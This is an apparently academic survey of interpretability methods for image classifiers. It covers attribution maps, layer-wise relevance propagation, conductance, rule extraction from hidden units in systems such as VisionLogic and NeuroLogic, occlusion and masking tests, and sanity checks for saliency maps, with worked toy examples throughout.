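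### Enlarged activation maps and Grad-CAM

The map of a channel that takes the least compute is its grid of activations, enlarged to the size of the image. It needs no baseline or gradient. A late layer might have a grid of 7 by 7 units for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each unit covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The enlarged grid shows where the channel is active but not which pixels caused the activity, and a unit in a late layer can depend on pixels far outside its square.

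Grad-CAM combines the grids of all the channels in a layer, according to how much each one affects a target further on. The weight wₖ of channel k is the average gradient of the target with respect to the channel's activations Aₖ, and the map is

ReLU(Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ)

If two channels have weights of 2 and −1 and activations of 3 and 4 at some position, the map's value there is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The target is usually a class score, but it can be any unit in a later layer. The main choice is which layer's grid to use, since earlier layers have finer grids but simpler features. The final ReLU removes all evidence against the target, whereas prediction difference analysis would show it.

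### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the target's value and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j distributes its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is unit i's activation times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions to j. A unit's relevance is the total relevance it receives.

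For c, we start with a relevance of 2.5. Unit a contributed 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to c and unit b contributed nothing, so a receives all 2.5. Pixels x1 and x2 contributed 2 and 3 to a, so x1 receives two fifths of the 2.5, or 1.0, and x2 receives three fifths, or 1.5. Gradient times input gives the same result, again because the network has no added constants.

The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions cancel out. If one input contributes 10 and another −9.9, the sum is 0.1, so the first receives 100 times the unit's relevance and the second −99 times. Practical versions therefore modify the rule, for example by adding a small number to the denominator, and often use a different rule for each type of layer. The user has to choose a rule instead of a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because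 the result depends on how the calculation is split into layers.

### Impact, necessity and sufficiency

These are the scores for unit c at (2, −3):

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
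| Occlusion with zero | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Prediction difference, values from five inputs | 0.44 | 1.86 | 2.3 |

All the methods except the gradient rank x2 above x1. This ranking doesn't show that x2 makes the condition "c is on and d is off" true, because none of the scores measures that.

Setting x2 to zero lowers c to 0.6, but c is still on and d is still off, so the condition holds. It also holds if only x1 is zero. Neither pixel is necessary on its own, even though both have a large impact on c. If both are zero, c is zero and the condition fails. A map made by zeroing one pixel at a time can't show this redundancy. If the map measured each pixel's effect on whether the condition holds, instead of its effect on c, it would be blank.

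Neither pixel's value is sufficient on its own. If x1 stays at 2 and x2 becomes 1, then a = 1 and b = 3, and c turns off. If x2 stays at −3 and x1 becomes −4, a turns off, and so does c.

| Statement about "c is on and d is off" at (2, −3) | x1 = 2 | x2 = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the pixel to zero lowers c | yes, by 1.0 | yes, by 1.9 |
| Setting the pixel to zero breaks the condition | no | no |
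| The pixel's value alone forces the condition | no | no |

Whether a pixel is necessary or sufficient depends on the allowed changes. x2 is necessary if its replacement value is 1, but not if it is 0. If each pixel can only move between its actual value and 0, either pixel alone is sufficient, because c stays at or above 0.6 with x1 fixed and at or above 1.5 with x2 fixed. The minimal assignments that Gopinath and colleagues compute with a solver describe sufficiency, so they can disagree with an attribution map without either being wrong.

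Teaching material sometimes blurs the difference between inputs that score highly and inputs that are necessary. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution for language models, introduces the topic as finding what a model used, but later warns that a high score doesn't prove an input is necessary. The warning also applies to pixels.

### Pixels that drive a unit and pixels that act through it

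A map of the pixels' impact on a hidden unit doesn't depend on anything after that unit. The extra unit e has the same formula as c but no outgoing connections, so it has no effect on the output. Its map at (2, −3) is still (1.0, 1.5), the same as c's. Finding which pixels affect the output through a particular unit requires a different calculation.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance for this purpose. It is the part of a pixel's integrated gradient for the output F that flows through unit u:

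conductance of u for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u) × (∂u/∂xᵢ) dα

At each point on the line from the baseline to the input, the first gradient measures how the output changes with the unit, and the second measures how the unit changes with the pixel. For unit e, the first gradient is always zero, so the unit's conductance is zero for every pixel.

Take (4, 3), which the network puts in class 2, with y1 = −0.2 as the output and a baseline of zero:

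| | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on a | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Impact on y1 through a | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Impact on b | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Impact on y1 through b | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Both pixels raise b, which lowers the score for class 1. The totals through a and b add up to y1, so completeness also holds for hidden layers. Pixel x1 raises y1 through a and lowers it through b. An ordinary map of y1 would merge these two effects into a single score of 1.6.

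With plain gradients, the two kinds of map for a single unit have the same pattern, because multiplying by ∂F/∂u changes only the strength and sign. The maps for a whole channel can look quite different, because the output may depend on the channel's activity in some parts of the picture and not in others.

A unit's total conductance over all pixels measures its importance to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photos with the Inception network, which has 5,484 channels in the layers they studied. When they removed channels in order of conductance, the prediction changed after an average of only 3.7 removals. Removing the top ten channels according to a rival measure, internal influence, changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photos. The channels' activations had a correlation of only 0.07 with the drop in the class score after removal. A unit can thus be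 strongly active in a picture and hardly affect the prediction, so a rule clause like "unit 12 is above 3.1" doesn't by itself show that the unit is important.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total can be computed without going through the pixels one by one. Their method multiplies the output's gradient with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation at each step along the line, then adds up the products. They named this Neuron Integrated Gradients, but Captum uses that name for a different measure, the integrated gradients of a hidden unit with respect to the pixels. Captum's counterpart to their method is called Layer Conductance, and Captum's *Layer Attribution* refers users who want the breakdown by pixel to Neuron Conductance.

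Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) introduced internal influence in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They first find the units with the most influence on a chosen quantity, measured by the average gradient of that quantity with respect to each unit over a set of pictures. Then they map which pixels drive those units. The quantity can be a difference between two scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible". In that example, the map of the most influential channel mostly highlighted the roof, which fits the difference between the two kinds of car. For "sports car" alone, the maps of the most influential units highlighted a wheel and the side of the car.

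To check that they had found the right units, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential ones in a layer and removed the rest. For "chainsaw", recall rose from 14% in the full network to 71%, with a precision of 100%. When they selected units by activation instead, recall was 21%. For both selection methods, they tried many numbers of units and reported the best result.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the influence measure ignores how the unit changed. If a unit computes −x and the output copies it, then raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, yet the unit's influence is +1, while its conductance is −1. This objection matters for ranking units, but less for the second step, which can use any attribution method.

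LRP has its own version for paths through hidden units. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, multiply the relevance of each unit in a chosen layer by a switch δⱼ, which is 1 for the selected units and 0 for the others:

relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ

One can trace how a "fur" channel contributes to the score for "dog" by passing relevance back from that score to the channel's layer, setting the relevance of all other channels to zero, and passing the rest back to the pixels. In the two-pixel network, selecting b at (4, 3) gives pixel relevances of (−0.4, −0.3), the same as conductance. Starting at the hidden unit instead, as in the calculation for c, produces a map of what drives that unit.

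Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a photo of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. Maps for individual channels showed that a channel for dots, active on the bird's torso, contributed most to the prediction. The researchers named the channels by interpreting example pictures, so these names need the same testing as any other name for a unit.

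### Hidden features in vision transformers

Activation maps are riskier to interpret in vision transformers than in convolutional networks, because every transformer layer mixes information from other patches into each patch's activations. A unit can therefore be active at one patch because of something on the other side of the picture.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) computed pixel impacts for features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a large version of CLIP, rather than for CLIP's own units. Each feature is a ReLU of a weighted sum of activations, so the same methods work on it as on any other unit. They took the patch where a feature was most active and used a version of LRP for transformers to trace that activation back through the autoencoder and CLIP to the picture.

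The patches with the highest attribution scores were often not the ones where the feature was most active. A feature they called "despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but its activation came from a frowning face and spilled pills elsewhere in the photo. To test the maps, they started with a blank image and inserted patches in ranked order. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution score than when they ranked them by how active the feature was at each patch. The LRP variant did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates scores from many partly covered copies of the image.

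The problem affected a minority of features. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few mismatches before layer 9 and a peak of about 14% in layer 22. For features that are active at the location of their cause, attribution improved the insertion test only modestly. A plain activation map is therefore often a fair guide, but it doesn't show which features are the exceptions. The insertion test measures recovery on a blank canvas, which is closer to sufficiency than to necessity. It doesn't show that removing the highlighted patches from the original photo would make the feature disappear.

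Other studies use maps of hidden features mainly as illustrations. *SALVE* (2025) applies Grad-FAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to autoencoder features in a smaller vision transformer. Maps for two features highlight a church and a springer spaniel, and the paper counts this as strong evidence that the features are meaningful. That claim seems too strong, because each feature is most active for its class, and a map that covers the whole object can't show whether the feature responds to churches, towers or pointed windows. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on such pictures and concentrating on late layers. It instead trains autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers.

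*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and Berend, 2025) focuses on how much hidden features matter to CLIP's predictions, because most studies had only looked at what the features respond to. It combined importance scores with a measure of how well each feature's content fits the predicted category. It found hundreds of features that influenced predictions for unexpected reasons, such as words with several meanings, text visible in the picture and quirks of the dataset. A map of what drives such a feature could look sensible without revealing that the network was using the feature for the wrong category.

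### Conditions with several clauses

So far, the target has been one unit, but most extracted rules involve several. A condition is either true or false, so its gradient is zero except at a threshold, where it is undefined. Gradient-based methods therefore need another target. With occlusion, we can check whether the condition still holds after each replacement.

One option is to draw a separate map for each unit. This loses no information, but a rule with 23 clauses could need 23 maps. Clauses that require a unit to be off are also harder to map. At (2, −3), unit d is zero and stays zero when either pixel is removed. Its map is therefore blank under every method in the earlier table except prediction difference and integrated gradients from (1, 1), which both involve inputs that turn d on. Using the weighted sum before the ReLU as the target solves this. For d this sum is −2.5, and its map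 from a baseline of zero is (−1.0, −1.5), so both pixels help to keep d off.

Adding the maps together can hide important pixels. For example, the condition "a is on and b is off" holds at (x1, x2) = (2, −3). Unit a is on because x1 − x2 = 5 is positive, and the map for this sum is (2, 3). Unit b is off because −(x1 + x2) = 1 is not negative, and the map for this sum is (−2, 3). The two maps add up to (0, 6), so x1 appears to have no impact, even though the condition fails if x1 rises above 3, which turns b on, or falls to −3, which turns a off.

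Another option is to measure how close the condition is to failing. The margin of "unit 12 is above 3.1" is the unit's activation minus 3.1, and the margin of the whole condition is the smallest margin of any clause. In the example, the margins are 5 and 1, so the overall margin is 1, and its map is (−2, 3), the same as for the clause about b. This map correctly shows that x1 pushes the condition towards failure, since setting x1 to zero would raise the margin from 1 to 3.

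The drawback is that the map leaves out clauses that hold by a wider margin. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x1, x2), which is the margin of the condition "x1 and x2 are both above zero". For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x1 and none to x2, though setting x2 to zero would reduce the margin just as much. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the pixels could be added, gives x1 and x2 half the credit each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

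Margins also need a common scale. If unit 12 ranges from 0 to 5 and unit 40 from 0 to 500, a margin of 2 is large for unit 12 but small for unit 40, and the smallest raw margin will usually belong to unit 12. Dividing each margin by the unit's standard deviation on the training pictures is a simple fix, but it can change which clause is tightest and therefore the whole map.

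## What happens when conditions and pixel maps are used together?

An attribution map for a condition doesn't by itself show that the highlighted pixels make the condition true. Several systems extract conditions from a hidden layer and link them to parts of an image. They differ mainly in how they check the link, and some don't check it at all.

### Trees with a picture at every split

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, trained MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units and grew a separate decision tree for each layer. For every training picture, they recorded which of the layer's units were on, which gives a code of 100 ones and zeros. They labelled each distinct code with the digit that most of its pictures show, and the tree learned to predict the digit from the code. These are averages over three networks:

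| Hidden layer | Distinct codes | Splits in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

In the first layer, nearly every one of the 55,000 training pictures has its own code, so the tree needs thousands of splits. By the tenth layer, most pictures of a given digit share one or two codes. The tenth-layer tree has only nine splits, the minimum for ten digits, because each digit needs at least one leaf. Its small size makes it easy to read but also suggests that the network has nearly finished classifying the picture by then. The fifth-layer tree is nearly as small and probably shows more about the steps in between.

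The later trees are about as accurate as the networks, which reach roughly 98%. Mouton and Davel take this as a sign that the trees closely mimic the networks. Accuracy only measures how often each classifier identifies the true digit, so a tree and a network that are each wrong on 2% of pictures could disagree on up to 4% of them. It would be better to measure how often they agree.

To illustrate a split, they take all the training pictures that satisfy the condition up to that point and average those that turn the new unit on separately from those that don't. In the tenth layer, the average for "unit 66 is on" is a 0, because only 0s turn that unit on. Several other units in that tree respond to more than one digit. In the fifth layer, some averages show a few oddly written digits with unusual codes. Discarding codes with fewer than 100 pictures shrinks the fifth layer's tree from 14 splits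 to nine and lowers its test accuracy to 96.41%.

Averaging the pictures that satisfy a condition shows what they look like, but not which pixels the condition depends on. In the two-pixel network, "b is off" and "a is on and b is off" hold for the same two of the five inputs, (1, −1) and (0, −1). Both conditions therefore get the same average, (0.5, −1), although only one of them depends on unit a. Mouton and Davel suggest replacing the averages with attribution maps, such as those from LRP, but their own experiments use only averages.

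### Object parts and frequent patterns

Some earlier work tried to attach conditions to parts of objects. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) retrained a network so that each channel in the top convolutional layer responded to a single object part, such as a bird's head, and then labelled the channels with part names. For each picture, they computed how much every channel contributed to the class score. They then merged pictures with similar contributions into a tree, which has a few typical cases near the top and individual pictures at the bottom.

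For a VGG-16 network that recognises birds, the second level of the tree had only five cases on average. These cases classified pictures with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for the network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also removed the channels for one part at a time and compared the change in the score with the tree's estimate. The two differed by 1.3% of the score on average. The five cases described individual channels much less accurately, and the contributions they estimated for the channels overlapped with the real ones by only 21%. The tree describes the retrained network, which may work differently from the original.

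In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) worked in the opposite direction, using maps to derive conditions. They drew a Grad-CAM map for each prediction, cut out the highlighted patches and listed the most active channels in each patch. An algorithm for finding frequent combinations of channels then produced rules such as "if channels 92, 274 and 288 are among the most active, the class is Siberian husky".

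Setting the channels in a class's rules to zero lowered VGG16's average accuracy from 71.59% to 45.67%. Removing ten random channels per class left it at 71.39%, so the network relies on the channels in the rules. Zeroing the channels chosen by an earlier method lowered accuracy to 50.53% with 5.4 channels per class instead of 10.2, so those channels mattered more on average. Meynen and colleagues also zeroed patches to check that they affected the class score. They linked patches to channels only by location and didn't check whether the patches caused the channels' activity.

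### How VisionLogic builds its conditions

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, do test whether a region of the picture keeps a condition true. Their system explains photo classifiers trained on ImageNet and uses the last hidden layer, from which the network computes each class score as a weighted sum:

score of class k = bₖ + Σⱼ Wₖⱼ × zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of unit j, Wₖⱼ is its weight for class k, and bₖ is a constant. VisionLogic ranks the units by how much they add to the predicted class's score. It starts from the constants alone and adds the units' contributions to all the class scores in that order, one unit at a time, until the predicted class has the highest score. It selects the units added up to that point for that picture.

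The units VisionLogic selects are sufficient for the prediction only when all other activations are zero. For the royal penguin in the prototype example, the royal beak adds 80 points to "royal" and none to "emperor", so VisionLogic would stop after that one unit. But if the other activations could take any value up to the beak's, "emperor" might win, so the solver-like calculation also had to include the emperor's neck patch.

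Next, VisionLogic turns each selected unit into a true/false condition, which Geng and colleagues call a predicate. To set the threshold for a class, they take the training pictures of that class for which the unit was selected and use the unit's lowest activation on them. If a unit was selected for three husky pictures, with activations of 2.4, 3.1 and 5.0, the condition for "husky" is "the unit's activation is at least 2.4". For negative activations, they use the highest value and require the activation to be at or below it. Each class has its own thresholds because one unit may respond to different things in different classes.

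A minimum is a loose threshold, since one unusual picture can lower it. This may partly explain why many conditions are true far more often than their units are selected. In one class of a vision transformer, a condition held for 78.1% of the pictures, but VisionLogic selected the unit for only 10.0%. In a class of the ConvNeXt network, the figures were 93.0% and 9.3%. This fits the earlier finding that an active unit may hardly affect the prediction.

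### How many conditions does a reader need?

Geng and colleagues extracted conditions from four networks. The table gives medians:

| Network | Units in the layer | Conditions per class | True per picture | Selected per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 81 | 9 | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 95 | 7 | 3 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 133 | 15 | 7 |

A single prediction is easy to read because it has only one to seven selected units. A whole class is harder, especially for Swin, where a typical class has 133 conditions, though about 23 of them account for 80% of the selections. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Swin has on the order of 100,000 conditions built from only 768 units. Someone could reuse a unit's name in other classes but would have to check each time that it still fits. In ConvNeXt, one unit is selected for at least 1% of the pictures in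 each of 534 classes, so a name like "fox ears" is unlikely to fit it in all of them.

A different problem with very short explanations is that they can be the same for different classes. One unit is usually enough to reproduce ResNet's prediction. Geng and colleagues name one of these units "bird beak" because it responds to the beaks of jays, vultures and kites. If this were the only unit selected for both a jay and a vulture, both explanations would be "it has a beak". Which bird the network predicts depends on the weights and the unit's exact activation, which the name leaves out.

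The conditions generalize well to new pictures. Between 98.6% and 99.5% of the units selected for validation pictures already had a condition for that class, and 97.4% to 98.9% of those met the threshold. These figures resemble recall but don't measure precision, because Geng and colleagues don't check how often pictures of other classes satisfy the same conditions.

### Blurring a region until the condition fails

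To connect a condition to the picture, VisionLogic draws a Grad-CAM map with the hidden unit as the target and tests what the map highlights:

1. Draw boxes around all areas where the map reaches at least 60% of its maximum.
2. Replace the contents of the boxes with a heavily blurred version of the picture.
3. Run the network again and check whether the condition still holds.
4. If it does, lower the cut-off by five percentage points and try again, down to 10%.
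5. If that fails too, repeat the search with Score-CAM, which weights each channel by how strongly the unit responds when only the areas where that channel is active stay visible.

VisionLogic accepts the first set of boxes that makes the condition false. If none does, it reports no region for that condition.

Geng and colleagues then name each condition themselves. A separate program marks the foreground objects inside the accepted boxes, and the researchers look for something that recurs across many pictures, such as a squirrel's tail or a bird's head. One ResNet condition picks out both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. The names are the researchers' judgement and rest partly on the marked foreground. VisionLogic never tests the foreground alone, so the unit may have turned off because the background inside the box was blurred.

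The test often exposes problems with maps that would otherwise have looked fine. Geng and colleagues tested 129 ResNet conditions on 100 validation pictures. For 34 of them, no Grad-CAM region made the condition false, even with the lowest cut-off. Score-CAM found a region for 21 of those 34, which raised the number of conditions with a successful region to 116, or 89.9%. For the vision transformer, the combined search found a region for 274 of 276 conditions.

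Blurring a large enough part of any photo will probably turn some units off, so Geng and colleagues repeated the search with randomly placed boxes of about the same size to put these success rates in context. On ResNet, the random boxes succeeded for 105 of the 129 conditions, or 81.4%, so the map added only 11 successes. The guided regions were smaller, with a median of 46.3% of the picture against 60.7% for the random boxes, but a region covering nearly half the picture still only vaguely locates the evidence a unit responds to. On the vision transformer, the medians were 24.0% for the guided regions and 27.9% for the random boxes.

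The results support guiding the search with maps, as Geng and colleagues say, but they also show that passing the test is weak evidence about location, because the search has up to 22 attempts per condition and any drop below the threshold counts. For example, if the threshold is 2.4 and a unit's activation is 2.5, a small disturbance almost anywhere could make the condition false, whereas an activation of 5.0 would have to fall by more than half. Reporting the size of the drop alongside the average drop for random boxes of the same size would distinguish these cases.

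### NeuroLogic and the cost of translating a rule

NeuroLogic, an earlier system from the same group, produces rules that can classify pictures on their own. For each ImageNet class, *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) took the 15 ResNet-50 units that contribute most to the class score and gave each a threshold. It then recorded which of the 15 conditions were true for each picture of the class. Every pattern of true and false conditions that occurred became one alternative in the rule, and classes had an average of 236 patterns. The rules were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network.

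NeuroLogic sets its thresholds to separate a class from the others. Suppose a unit has activations of 2.4, 3.1 and 5.0 on three husky pictures and 1.0, 2.6 and 2.8 on three pictures of other animals. VisionLogic's threshold of 2.4 would include all the huskies and two of the other animals. NeuroLogic uses the threshold that maximizes the share of huskies at or above it plus the share of other pictures below it. This sum is 1.33 at 2.4 and reaches its maximum of 1.67 at 3.1, so NeuroLogic uses 3.1, which excludes all the other animals but also one husky.

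To name the conditions, Geng and colleagues masked regions of a picture until a condition became false. This gave them rules in words, including "nose and ears and legs, therefore English springer". They report that this rule describes all 892 pictures of English springers, so its recall is 100%. If the rule is taken literally, its precision would be very low, because nearly every dog has a nose, ears and legs. The hidden units may respond to details typical of springers, but the names "nose" and "ears" leave those details out.

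An experiment on MNIST measured how much such a translation reduces accuracy. Rules extracted from a network with four layers of 256 units were 89.38% accurate on test pictures, against 97.64% for the network. Replacing each hidden condition with a visible one lowered the rules' accuracy to 83.44%. A visible condition is true when enough bright pixels in the picture overlap the pixels to which the unit gives the most weight. This is a stricter test than masking, because the description has to predict when the hidden condition holds. A similar test for "nose" would count how often the hidden condition agrees with people's labels of which photos show a nose.

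### Learning a mask that preserves hidden activations

VisionLogic and NeuroLogic remove a region to see whether a condition fails. Activation matching keeps a region and removes the rest. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network to produce a mask m for a picture x, with 1 for each pixel to keep and 0 for each pixel to turn black. The training penalises differences between the hidden activations φ of the original and those of the masked picture m ⊙ x:

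activation mismatch = Σₗ αₗ × d(φₗ(x), φₗ(m ⊙ x))

The sum runs over several layers l, d measures the distance between two sets of activations, and αₗ weights each layer. Other penalties push the masked picture towards the same label and class probabilities and make the mask small, sharp-edged and connected. The last penalty requires the label to stay the same when random values replace the masked-out pixels.

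For a photo of an Entlebucher, a Swiss mountain dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels and ResNet-18 still gave the right label. For an otter, it kept about 2%, mostly the face and fur. When the network mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask highlighted the decorative print on the seat. Suhail and colleagues present such examples but don't measure success over a larger set of pictures.

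Their follow-up paper, *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), gives reason to doubt that such small masks preserve the hidden activations. When they matched activations without the penalties on size, the mask kept nearly the whole picture. A mask with 5% of the pixels is therefore a compromise between matching the activations and staying small. The network's confidence in "Entlebucher" also rose from 0.26 to 0.53 once the background was gone, so the masked picture didn't reproduce the original computation very closely.

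The result also depends on how heavily the user penalises mask size. In five examples from different networks, Suhail and colleagues used size penalties from 5.3 to 80 and adjusted the other weights for each picture. Going from a light penalty to a heavy one shrinks what the mask shows from a whole dog to a small patch of it. The method also penalises mismatches with the model's behaviour, but it doesn't rule them out. To describe the explanations as guaranteed to replicate that behaviour, as they do, would need a proof like those for minimal assignments.

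The method could also test a single condition, such as "unit 12 is above 3.1", by searching for the smallest mask that keeps it true, rather than one that matches thousands of activations. The result would be easy to check by running the network on the masked picture.

### Removing the region and keeping only the region

Removing a region tests whether it is necessary for a condition, given the rest of the picture, while keeping only that region tests whether it is sufficient, given whatever fills the rest. In a photo of two foxes, a unit that responds to fox ears may stay active when one fox's ears are blurred, because the other fox's ears are still visible. Each pair of ears would then fail the removal test but might pass the retention test. VisionLogic handles such cases by blurring all the highlighted boxes together.

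Both results depend on the fill. Take the input (1, −1), the condition "a is on and b is off" and x2 as the region to test:

| Fill value | Replace x2: does the condition fail? | Keep x2 and replace x1: does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| −1 | no | no |

With a fill of 0, x2 looks sufficient, as it did on the earlier map with a zero baseline, but the other two fills show that x1 matters too. With a fill of −1, replacing x2 changes nothing, since x2 is already −1. Blurring has the same weakness because it removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour. A unit that responds to blue sky may therefore stay active after VisionLogic blurs the sky.

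A more general objection is that the network wasn't trained to handle pictures with blurred rectangles, black surroundings or random noise, which look like nothing in its training data. In the VisionLogic paper, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a change in activation may come from the alteration itself rather than the missing evidence, and call this an open problem. Retention tests are more vulnerable to it because they replace most of the picture. In the Entlebucher example, 95% of the pixels were artificial.

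One response is to use several fills. If a condition fails whether the region is blurred, greyed out, filled with noise or covered with a patch from another photo, the failure is less likely to be due to a quirk of one fill. Activation matching partly does this by using both black and random backgrounds, but it compares hidden activations only on the black background. On the random background, it requires only that the label stay the same. A mask could therefore pass both checks even if the condition of interest fails on the random background.

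Testing a region with several fills doesn't rule out effects that all the fills share, such as those caused by the sharp edges of a box. Comparing the results with random boxes helps, because these have the same kind of edges in other places. Random boxes succeeded 81.4% of the time on ResNet, which suggests that many of VisionLogic's successes there come from damage to the picture as a whole or the loss of evidence spread across it. The evidence that a region matters is stronger if several fills make the condition false and boxes of the same size elsewhere usually leave it true.

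## Do saliency maps depend on the model they explain?

An attribution map of a bird photo may trace the bird's outline because the network relies on the outline, or because outlines stand out in any photo. In the second case, a network that has learned nothing would produce much the same map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some popular methods did badly on them.

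### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and redraws the map for the same picture. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back towards the pixels. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained.

The second test trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise which label goes with which picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks this way until their answers matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training pictures, but on new pictures the networks did no better than guessing. A map that shows what makes a picture a 7 should look different for such a network than for one trained on the real labels.

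They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. To compare maps, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores, which is high if both maps put the pixels in a similar order;
- the same correlation after removing the plus and minus signs;
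- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows;
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Guided backpropagation, one of the methods tested, computes a gradient but sets every negative signal to zero when it passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
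|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | the map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | the signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | the map hardly changes |

The results in the middle row depend on whether the rank correlation includes signs. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird. Both methods in that row multiply a gradient by the picture, so the picture remains visible in the map even if the gradient is noise. On MNIST, the background pixels are zero, so any gradient gives a map in the shape of the digit.

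The label test gave similar results. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, whereas guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

A software bug partly caused the original results for guided backpropagation. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that the bug had kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own tests, randomising the last layer, which determines the class, still didn't change the maps.

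### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where brightness changes sharply, and it needs no training data or classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for Inception v3 and found a striking resemblance, especially to the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM.

The edges in a bird photo include the beak and the wings, which a viewer would accept as reasons for the label "bird". An edge detector's output would therefore pass as an explanation of the classifier, even though it was made without using the classifier. So a map's plausible appearance is no evidence that it explains the network.

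Untrained convolutional networks can produce edge-like saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the picture, then applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient for a pixel depends on which of the nine units around it are on. In an even area, all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the states differ, so the edge shows up in the map.

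But a resemblance to edges doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet pictures, its maps for a trained network and a fully random one had a correlation of only 0.278. The area both maps selected was 4.2% of the area either selected.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

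*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. For example, a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), might pass through four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters produce positive weighted sums, so only they are active, and the weights of both point partly in the direction of the patch.

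To get back to the pixels, an ordinary gradient multiplies each active filter by the signal from the layer above and adds the results. If the active filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and their signals are 1 and −1, the sum is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation sets the −1 to zero and gets (1, 1), which is closer to the patch's direction. With hundreds of random filters, its sum is close to a copy of the patch, because the parts of the filters that point in other directions cancel out.

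Nie and colleagues proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the guided map is approximately the picture itself, whichever class it is meant to explain. The ordinary gradient in such a network is random noise. Small filters help because it takes few random filters to reconstruct a small patch of pixels. In their experiments, 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer picture than 70,000 units each connected to every pixel.

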